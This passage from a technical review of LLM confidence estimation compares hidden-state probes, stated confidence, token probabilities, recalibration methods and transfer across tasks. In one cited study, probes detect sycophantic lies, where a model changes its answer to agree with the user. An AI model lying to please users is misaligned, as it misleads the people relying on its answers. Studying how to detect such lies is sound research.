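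Several studies compare a probe with the model's stated confidence, using the kind of question the probe was trained on. The table shows four comparisons, all made without recalibrating either score.

| Target model and task | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
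| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 0.085 | 0.030 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The first three rows come from Sarfati and colleagues. Eternis-Forecaster 8B is a version of Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting, and it is right about 37% of the time. Its stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but much too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. The probe's probabilities were close to the actual rates across the range. Its input was a summary of how the dimensions of the hidden states varied together from token to token over most of the reasoning.

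The probe did not rank the forecasts better, so its advantage was entirely in the probabilities it assigned. The test had only 302 questions, with ten forecasts for each. Sarfati and colleagues appear to have chosen the probe's design and layer partly based on results on those questions, which would favour the probe slightly.

The probe also ranked forecasts better than the stated confidence did on Zhipu AI's two GLM models, which had no special training in forecasting. But GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during its reasoning, where the probe could read it. On the 423 usable forecasts without a drafted answer, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.111. For GLM-4.5-Air, the lead was still 0.110 after Sarfati and colleagues removed the forecasts in which the model had mentioned a probability early.

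Kale compared probes with the model's stated confidence in three domains, using five open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how much better the best probe did than the stated confidence when both were measured after the model answered.

| Domain | Reduction in ECE | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Logic | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.07 |

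Before the model answered, the probe's advantage in mathematics was even smaller, and it reduced ECE by only 0.01. Other predictors that see only the question also gave weak results on mathematics.

Xi and colleagues drew ten answers to each factual question from two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and applied a probe to the hidden state just before each final answer. Over all the answers, the probe did better than the model's stated confidence on every measure. But it mainly detected which questions the model could answer. When they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common one.

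*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability that a particular answer is right from the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the question. The success rate, which P(IK) also estimates, is more useful for deciding how many attempts to make, while the probability that a particular answer is right is more useful for deciding whether to show that answer.

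### Giving the stated number the same labels

These comparisons are uneven because the probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of graded answers, while the stated confidence usually comes from prompting the model, without training on such answers. The probe learns from the labels which answers are more likely to be right and how often the model is right overall. Recalibration on the same labels can also adjust the stated confidence to reflect how often the model is right overall.

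Kale's sampling makes this advantage especially large. To get stable measurements, he selected examples so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a dataset. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9. Its ECE is 0 on its ordinary questions but 0.25 on a sample where 65% of its answers are right. A probe trained on that sample learns the 65% rate, but the model receives no information about it.

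Xi and colleagues did recalibrate the model's stated confidence, using graded answers from TriviaQA, the dataset they had also used to train the probe. The table shows the results for Ministral-3-8B on other TriviaQA questions.

| Score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.247 | 0.263 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.020 | 0.188 |
| Probe | 0.023 | 0.105 |

Recalibration removed the probe's advantage in ECE. For Qwen3-14B, ECE was also almost equal, at 0.013 for the recalibrated number and 0.015 for the probe. But the probe still had a clearly better Brier score for Ministral, because recalibration did not change the ranking of the stated numbers, whose AUROC was 0.669 before and after. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* likewise found that a recalibration curve fitted to stated scores preserved their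 order in all 22 combinations of model and task. Xi and colleagues' recalibrated numbers also lost much of their calibration on other datasets.

Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in 842 questions on facts and mathematics. The calibrated stated confidence and the probe had almost the same ECE, at 0.033 and 0.034. To separate calibration from sorting, they split the Brier score into three parts:

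$$\text{Brier} \approx \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, where lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each score bin is from the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$, so it is high when the scores separate easy cases from hard ones. The last term depends only on the questions. The models were right 28% of the time, so a predictor that always output 0.28 would have a Brier score of about 0.202. Stated confidence scored 0.171 and the probe scored 0.152. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average, and in nine of the ten groups of questions it never rose above 0.50.

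That comparison probably understates what a probe can do, because Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the model's answers would agree with each other rather than whether they were correct. Agreement among ten sampled answers was the best signal in their study, with a Brier score of 0.147, but it requires about ten times the computation.

On familiar data, most of the probe's advantage in calibration comes from the labels used to train it, but its advantage in ranking is usually real. The exception is Eternis-Forecaster, whose stated probabilities already ranked forecasts as well as the probe did, so a recalibration curve that lowered 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would probably remove most of the probe's advantage. An operator who has graded answers but no access to the weights should recalibrate the stated number. An operator who also has the weights can use the same labels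 to train a probe, and Srey and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred may be enough.

### Training the model to state a better number

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged. A developer can also train the model so that the number it states carries more information.

Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which adds a penalty based on the Brier score. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence $q$, the reward with equal weights is

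$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q - p)^2$. The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The first term grows with $p$, so the model gains nothing by choosing an answer it can more easily be sure is wrong. With an even chance of being right, the average reward is 0.25 for stating 0.5 and only about 0.05 for stating 0.95.

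A reward of this kind does not guarantee that the model learns to use all the information in its hidden states. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with DCPO, a later method that trains the reasoning and the confidence separately because the two goals can conflict. They then trained a probe on the resulting model, using ordinary mathematics problems. On harder competition problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for the best alternative, the model's token probabilities. This lead of 0.064 was less than half the probe's lead of 0.143 over token probabilities in the original model. The recalibrated stated confidence had a better ECE than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143.

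Xi and colleagues trained the model to state its probe's score as its confidence. The model answered each TriviaQA question 20 times, writing its reasoning and confidence each time. They then replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score for that response. For example, Qwen3-14B answered, with a confidence of 85, that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The probe gave this answer 0.665, so they changed 85 to 66 and left the rest unchanged, including the wrong answer (the correct one is Glasgow). Another model then checked that the tone of the reasoning fitted the new number. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of these edited responses.

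The table shows what happened to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on new TriviaQA questions.

| Source of the stated number | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 |
| Original model, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.825 |
| Trained on its success rate for each question | 0.093 | 0.878 |
| Trained on the probe's score for each response | 0.024 | 0.928 |
| Trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.930 |

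Unlike recalibration, the training improved the ranking as well as the calibration. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 73% for the original model. Fine-tuning on responses with the original numbers left ECE at 0.159, so the improvement came from the probe's scores.

Training on the probe's scores also worked better than training on the measured success rates, even though the success rates were more accurate. Xi and colleagues suggest that the scores are easier to learn because they come from the model's own hidden states. A success rate also includes variation that the hidden states don't encode, which the model can only memorise one question at a time.

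The model trained on the probe also inherits its failure to detect consistent errors. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU and asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, all the confidence scores stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89, and the probe's average was 0.67.

This kind of training can also fail outright. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered his method and success criteria before testing Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and used the number that were right to set a target confidence between 5% and 95%. To avoid teaching the model false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right. After fine-tuning, the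 AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy from 57% to 50%.

The filter had removed almost every example with a low target, so the model learned to state 95% confidence for every question. When Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on each question having its own target. He did not preregister this second experiment, and it covers only one small model.

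The trained model also stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. Accuracy again fell by more than 7 points. A probe on the original model's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.837 and required no change to the model. Cacioli's training targets came from repeated sampling rather than a probe, so his failure is not direct evidence against teaching a model its probe's score. But it shows that the training data must include answers the model should doubt, and Xi and colleagues' data included many of them.

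### Closed models and their guesses

Xi and colleagues' method needs the model's weights for training but only text afterwards, so the developer of a closed model could use it to give customers better confidence estimates. Outsiders couldn't probe the model to check them. Kale could test only stated confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The confidence these two models stated before answering was clearly more predictive than that of the five open models only on logic, where the average AUROC was 0.73 for the closed models and 0.56 for the open ones. On facts, both groups averaged 0.61, and on mathematics the closed models averaged 0.61 and the open ones 0.59.

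More recent evidence on whether frontier models answer when they don't know comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in November 2025. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The best models at the time scored only slightly above zero.

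Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all of a model's responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates in December, at about 4%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

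Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the test, had the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right where it gave a wrong answer, was therefore about 57%. A model with little knowledge can still have a low rate. The small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

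The large differences between leading models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them. But the rate doesn't measure stated confidence, because it counts a wrong answer the same whether the model states it with high or low confidence.

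## What happens when the subject or task changes

An operator can train a correctness predictor only on questions with graded answers, and users' later questions will differ from these. The subject may change, for example from trivia to medicine. The task or answer format may also change, for example from short answers to summaries, or the operator may replace the target model. These changes often happen together, since a new task usually brings new subjects and longer or shorter answers.

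Replacing the target model is the most disruptive change for a probe. The operator has to train a new one, because two models' hidden states have no common coordinates and often differ in length. A judge that reads text can keep working, as the generalized correctness model of Xiao and colleagues did on two models absent from its training data. Changing the target model's settings can also affect a probe. Xi and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 to produce training data, and chose their probe's layer again because the temperature shifts the hidden states. The best layer moved from 20 to 24 for Ministral-3-8B and stayed the same for Qwen3-14B.

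### Cues that hold in only one dataset

A predictor can rely on cues, such as answer length, that track correctness only in its training set. Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions and gets 60 right. It tends to ramble when it lacks the answer, so 48 of the 60 right answers are short, but only 10 of the 40 wrong ones are. A predictor that uses only length scores short answers 0.83 and long ones 0.29, which match their actual success rates. Its AUROC is 0.78.

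The operator then asks for a sentence of explanation with every answer. All the answers are now long, so the predictor gives each one a probability of 0.29. AUROC falls to 0.5, and if 60% of the answers are still right, the probabilities are 0.31 too low. Testing the predictor on more trivia would not have revealed the problem.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* reports a similar pattern for Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on TriviaQA with ordinary labels had an AUROC of 0.769 on TriviaQA, 0.654 on HaluEval (another question set) and 0.541 on PopQA, whose questions cover obscure subjects. With balanced labels, which remove such cues, the AUROC fell slightly to 0.759 on TriviaQA but rose to 0.745 on HaluEval and 0.653 on PopQA.

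Simplifying the probe's input can also hurt its performance more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. When the same researchers reduced Gemma's 2,304-dimensional hidden states to the 64 main directions in the TriviaQA data, the probe kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it kept 72% on TriviaQA, but its PopQA result was indistinguishable from chance.

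### A probe, an assessor and stated confidence on the same questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared three predictors on the same test questions. The first was a probe, a difference of means at the last token of the question. The second was an assessor, a logistic regression on an OpenAI text embedding of the question. They trained both only on TriviaQA. For the third, which required no training, they asked each model, before it answered, for the percentage chance that it would answer correctly.

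Three of the new test sets had factual questions about which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a particular Olympic event. The other two were simple arithmetic problems, such as 531 times 955, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table gives AUROC for two of the six target models.

| Test questions | Assessor, Llama 3.3 70B | Stated, Llama 3.3 70B | Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Assessor, Llama 3.1 8B | Stated, Llama 3.1 8B | Probe, Llama 3.1 8B |
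|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 | 0.852 | 0.502 | 0.804 |
| Birth years | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.499 | 0.722 |
| Cities | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 | 0.663 | 0.500 | 0.732 |
| Medals | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.770 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
| Arithmetic | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.835 | 0.528 | 0.623 | 0.858 |
| GSM8K | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499 | 0.558 | 0.540 | 0.534 |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the assessor wasn't the best method on any dataset, including the one it was trained on. The probe did best on all the factual questions. Stated confidence did best on arithmetic, perhaps because the model gave lower confidence for multiplying large numbers than for adding them. The probe performed at chance on GSM8K.

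Whether the assessor does worse than the probe on TriviaQA depends on the type of classifier. An assessor using boosted decision trees scored 0.853 on TriviaQA, above the probe's 0.826, but only 0.516 on birth years and 0.608 on cities. For the smaller Llama, the simpler assessor also beat the probe on TriviaQA, by 0.048, but did worse on every other dataset except GSM8K, where both were close to chance. The assessor beat the probe on TriviaQA for all five smaller models. On the three new factual datasets, the probe had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 cases across the six models.

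A plausible explanation is that the embedding mainly represents what a question is about. The assessor can learn which trivia topics a model gets wrong, but that is little help in predicting which of two cities the model can locate. The hidden state may also reflect whether the model has information about a particular city. But the study didn't test whether another language model's hidden states would transfer equally well, so the result doesn't show that the useful information is found only in the target model.

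After a change of subject, a probe often still ranked answers well even though the old cutoff between "right" and "wrong" no longer worked. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.842 on cities. But with a cutoff chosen on TriviaQA, its accuracy was only 0.515, apparently with right and wrong answers weighted equally. A probe trained on cities reached 0.762. On arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's probe had an accuracy of 0.520 with the TriviaQA cutoff, while one trained on arithmetic reached 0.943. An operator who ranks answers for review might be able to use such a probe unchanged, but one who blocks answers below a fixed score would need labeled answers from the new subject.

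The GSM8K result comes from a prompt that asked for the final number without working, and the models answered only 11% to 44% of the questions correctly, so it does not show that probes fail on mathematics in general. Probes trained on GSM8K itself had accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for those trained on TriviaQA, so the hidden states did contain some usable information. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also reports that linear probes trained on mathematics and coding questions can predict success on such questions before the model has written anything.

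The choice of layer also contributed to the failure. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the best layer on TriviaQA was 76 of 80. At layer 32, a probe apparently still trained on TriviaQA scored 0.979 on arithmetic and 0.625 on GSM8K, higher than stated confidence scored on either. The researchers used the test datasets to find layer 32, so these scores are optimistic, and an operator without labels from the new task wouldn't have known to choose that layer.

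### Larger shifts

Questions about birth years and Olympic medals are still similar to trivia questions. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied larger changes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained over 2,000 probes in a testing framework called ProbeDrift, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each main probe had 1,800 training examples, so differences in the amount of data couldn't explain the results.

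ProbeDrift keeps the test questions fixed and changes where the training examples come from, using five settings. In the easiest setting, the training examples come from the same dataset as the test questions. The next setting uses nine other datasets, which include both question answering and summarisation. The remaining three settings use a single other dataset from the same task as the test questions, several datasets from the other task, and a single dataset from the other task.

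The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, averaged over three datasets with short answers. The probes are small neural networks like Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA.

| Training data | Llama, middle layer | Llama, last layer | Gemma, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
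| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The probability the model assigns to its whole answer, which needs no training data, scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. The middle-layer probe on Llama beat this token-probability score only when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Of the 11 trained methods Stacey and colleagues tested, only one beat it in any shifted setting, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method uses the token-probability score as an input.

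The results don't get steadily worse from row to row, because a dataset from the same task isn't necessarily more similar to the test. For short answers, the only same-task dataset was MedQUAD, a collection of medical questions, and training on it worked less well than training on three sets of summaries. Variety in the training data may therefore matter more than matching the task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that subject, length and difficulty change together in their settings. The figures are also uncertain, since most come from a single training run. On a smaller group of datasets, one Llama probe trained on the other task scored 0.30 in a single run but averaged 0.22 over five. Using four times as much training data raised the single-run score only to 0.32.

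On long answers, which averaged 37 words, almost every method was close to chance after the subject or task changed. The middle-layer probe's score on Llama fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Token probabilities were no better than chance, scoring −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma.

Part of this failure may come from the grading. The main experiments used AlignScore, a model that rates how well an answer agrees with a reference. When Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade both the training and test answers, the probe scored 0.69 on biomedical questions after training on familiar data, 0.31 after training on nine other datasets and 0.46 after training on the other task. But the probe trained on GPT-5's grades scored −0.08 on familiar data when AlignScore graded the test, so the two graders evidently rate long answers differently. In a small check with 50 pairs of summaries, GPT-5's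 grades matched human preferences better than AlignScore's did, but the margins of error overlapped.

### Why the middle layers and averaging help

The choice of layer makes little difference on familiar data but matters more when the task changes. Averaged over both models and a smaller group of datasets, the PRR was 0.58 for the middle layer and 0.52 for the last layer. When the probes were trained on the other task, it fell to 0.25 for the middle layer and −0.05 for the last. Xi and colleagues' probes on reasoning models also did worse on unfamiliar datasets at layers closer to the output.

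Stacey and colleagues don't establish the cause. One likely reason is that the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state, so much of that state must encode the exact wording of the output. That wording changes with the task, so a probe that relies on it will make errors on a new task. Middle layers probably encode more about the question's content and less about the answer's wording.

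The choice of token also matters more when the task changes. On familiar data, a probe on the final answer token scored 0.57, and a probe on the average over all answer tokens scored 0.58. When the training data came from the other task, the final-token probe scored 0.09 and the averaged one 0.25. The final token's hidden state may mostly reflect how answers in one dataset end. Averaging dilutes features that appear at only one position and keeps those that appear throughout the answer.

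More elaborate probes didn't help much. After training on the other task, a linear probe fitted in small steps scored 0.26 and a neural network scored 0.25. The linear probe scored only 0.05 when fitted with an exact formula, so the training procedure mattered more than the neural network's extra layers.

### Falling back on token probabilities

Since probes do better on familiar questions and token probabilities hold up better elsewhere, a system could switch between them. Stacey and colleagues propose a rule for this called Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how far a new example is from the training data using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each dimension normally varies. It then ranks this distance among those of the $N$ training examples. If the new example has rank $r$ from the closest, its relative distance is $R = r/(N+1)$, and the weight on the token-probability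 score is

$$w = \begin{cases} R + 0.5 & \text{if } R \le 0.5, \\ 1 & \text{if } R > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The probe gets the remaining weight, $1 - w$. Both scores are first converted to ranks to put them on the same scale. An example with a relative distance of 0.1 gets 60% of its score from the token probabilities and 40% from the probe. The probe gets no weight once an example is farther away than about half of the training data. This will happen for many familiar questions too, since half of the training examples are also beyond that point.

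On short answers from Llama, the rule scored 0.66 with familiar training data, better than the probe (0.63) or the token probabilities (0.57) alone. It scored 0.61 after training on nine other datasets and 0.57 in the three harder settings, the same as the token probabilities. For Gemma, it scored 0.61 after training on the nine datasets, slightly below the token probabilities at 0.64. Most of the rule's robustness therefore comes from no longer using the probe in the harder settings.

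Hybrid Back-Off fails on long answers because the score it falls back on has almost no predictive value there. Even with familiar training data, the method lowered the PRR from the probe's 0.32 to 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. The published version also ranks each score against the whole test set, so an operator who scores answers one at a time would need a stored sample of earlier scores for comparison.

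### Reconciling the two studies

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe a probe that transfers across factual subjects, while Stacey and colleagues find that probes are not robust in almost every shifted setting. Much of the difference comes from the baselines they compared the probes with. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an assessor and the model's stated confidence, which they asked for before the model answered, when it is usually less informative. They didn't test token probabilities, which beat nearly every other method in ProbeDrift. Token probabilities might have beaten their probes too, although they are available only after the model has answered.

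The two studies also tested different shifts. The probes that transferred well were trained on a large, varied trivia set and tested on other short factual questions, whereas some of the ProbeDrift probes were trained only on summaries or medical questions. Srey and colleagues' results are consistent with both studies. Their hidden-state probes did nearly as well on new datasets in a familiar format but lost most of their advantage when the format changed.

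The AUROC and PRR figures look further apart than they are because chance is 0.5 for AUROC and 0 for PRR. A middle-layer probe with a PRR of 0.26 to 0.46 still ranks answers much better than chance, so it is useful to someone with no other score. For short answers in an unfamiliar domain, an operator who can see token probabilities would do better to use those.

All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and ProbeDrift's main models have 8 and 9 billion. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, the 70-billion-parameter model transferred well between the most dataset pairs. But it was the only model of that size, so this result is weak evidence that transfer improves with scale.

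### One signal or several

If a model represents correctness the same way in every task, more varied training data should eventually give a probe that works on all of them. If each task has its own signal, an operator will need labeled answers from each one. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes didn't transfer between tasks, but its results didn't show whether the probes had learned accidental cues or whether no common signal existed. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more datasets and reported evidence of a shared signal.

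*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer between ten datasets on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, which on their own would suggest a common signal, but little of the apparent transfer remained after the researchers subtracted the AUROC of their best score based on the model's output probabilities. Their measure also counted a reversed ranking as a success, which is generous because an operator without labels wouldn't know to reverse it.

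The remaining transfer was mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts about films and answering trivia, or different tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" signals. Later studies found similar limits. Yang and colleagues found that probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. Kale found no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

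*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) examines why probes transfer poorly between tasks. The researchers trained linear probes on seven datasets and compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two probes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general factual questions, had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. The hidden states formed clusters by task, and the difference between the states for right and wrong answers was small compared with the distance between clusters.

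In experiments by Azizian and colleagues, labels from the new task helped a probe much more than extra variety from old tasks. Probes trained on six of the seven datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained only on that dataset. When the researchers added the seventh dataset to the training mixture, the probe did only slightly worse than the specialised one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that failed transfer doesn't prove there is no common signal. A probe trained on one domain may pick up both general features and features specific to that domain, and the specific ones can hurt its performance elsewhere. They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements, including logic, fiction and ethics, and with several forms of lying. Probes trained on any one kind of statement worked on the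 other four but largely failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one.

This is good evidence that a common direction can exist, but it is of limited use for unfamiliar questions because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. The data also consisted of statements and lies, and a model that is mistaken rather than lying may have no internal sign that its answer is false.

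Ying and colleagues explained nearly all of the variation in transfer ($R^2 = 0.98$) with a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. Calculating either requires a second probe trained on the new domain, so an operator without new labels can't use them to predict whether the old probe will work.

Transfer also depends on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred only weakly to factual statements when the prompt contained no instructions. When the prompt asked the model to assess whether the statement was true, the AUROC rose to 0.96. Even with this instruction, transfer still failed on harder tasks.

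### Whether stated confidence transfers better

If a developer hasn't trained a model to state its confidence, its stated confidence has no training set for new questions to differ from. It may still be more reliable on some subjects or tasks than on others. Xi and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's stated confidence with a probe trained only on TriviaQA.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
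|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| MATH-500 | 94% | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.638 | 0.864 |

On the two new factual sets, EntityQuestions and NQ-open, the probe had better calibration and ranking than the model's stated confidence. On a third, SimpleQA, where the model was right only 7% of the time, the ECE was 0.661 for stated confidence and 0.075 for the probe. The model's stated confidence stayed high as the questions got harder, so its calibration got worse.

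In mathematics, the probe still ranked answers much better than the model's stated confidence did, but its probabilities were far too low, since it had been trained on questions with a 73% success rate. Stated confidence was well calibrated there mainly because the model was nearly always confident and nearly always right. The comparison covers only the 70% of responses from which the researchers' program could extract a confidence score.

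The tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't show a general advantage for stated confidence either. On GSM8K, where their probes were weakest, stated confidence beat the probe for only two of six models, and its best AUROC was 0.598.

Training a model to state more accurate confidence scores may transfer better than using the probe itself. Xi and colleagues' version of Qwen3-14B, trained on the probe's scores for trivia questions, had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.872 on MATH-500. It kept the probe's ranking ability without its poor calibration. A model trained in the same way on the original stated confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.718, so the probe's scores seem to have caused most of the improvement in ranking. These results cover one model on one set of mathematics problems, and the model solved most of them, which makes good calibration easier.

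Reinforcement learning can also improve stated confidence on tasks outside the training data, but this depends on the training set, according to *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025). Training on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, improved confidence estimates on medical cases, but training on the medical cases didn't improve them on HotpotQA.

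## From a raw score to a probability and a decision

A predictor may still rank answers well on new questions but give them the wrong probabilities. Recalibration corrects the probabilities by using a small graded sample to fit a function from each score to the share of answers with that score that are right. The operator then applies this function to every later score. This takes far less data than training a new predictor because the function has only one input.

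### Three ways to fit the function

Platt scaling uses a curve with two parameters. It turns the score $s$ into log-odds, multiplies them by $a$, adds $b$ and turns the result back into a probability:

$$\hat p = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Logistic regression on the graded answers finds $a$ and $b$. A value of $a$ below 1 pulls extreme scores towards 0.5, and $b$ moves all scores up or down. In the running example of 100 answers, 45 of the 60 answers scored 0.9 are right, and so are 24 of the 40 scored 0.6. The fit gives $a \approx 0.39$ and $b \approx 0.25$, which moves 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. A new answer scored 0.8 would get about 0.69.

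Temperature scaling is a simpler version with $b$ fixed at 0. It can move a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below 0.5, which is a problem for a model that is confident and usually wrong. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, temperature scaling cut the ECE of Gemma3-1B's stated confidence on science questions from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.030.

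Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It starts with the accuracy at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose accuracies are in the wrong order. Suppose 14 of 20 answers scored 0.7 are right, 12 of 20 scored 0.8, and 9 of 10 scored 0.9. The accuracies are 70%, 60% and 90%, so the method merges the first two groups and gives both their joint accuracy of 65%. It can fit almost any rising curve, but each merger removes a distinction between answers and leaves an operator fewer places to set a threshold. In the same study of small models, isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5 on average, and to one in the worst cases, while Platt scaling kept them all.

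A spline is a smooth curve made of pieces joined at a few points, called knots. It can bend more than Platt's curve and avoids isotonic regression's steps. Xiao and colleagues used splines with two or four knots for their main results.

No recalibration method is best everywhere. For a judge that Xiao and colleagues deliberately trained with a poor batch size, ECE was 0.146 before recalibration, 0.034 after isotonic regression, 0.052 after a spline and 0.102 after Platt scaling. On judges that were already well calibrated, Platt scaling made ECE worse by 0.013 on average. Xiao and colleagues may have applied it to the probabilities instead of the log-odds, in which case no choice of $a$ and $b$ leaves the scores unchanged. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with Platt scaling best in five of six comparisons and isotonic regression unstable on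 small samples.

### How many labels it takes

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) varied the number of graded items used to recalibrate Laya, a small model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. To cut the average calibration error by at least 35%, temperature scaling needed 10 items per type of question, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 items, Platt scaling had the lowest error. The items were synthetic and labelled by another language model, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact numbers. Khan and Misri didn't test splines, which Xiao and colleagues fitted on about 700 answers.

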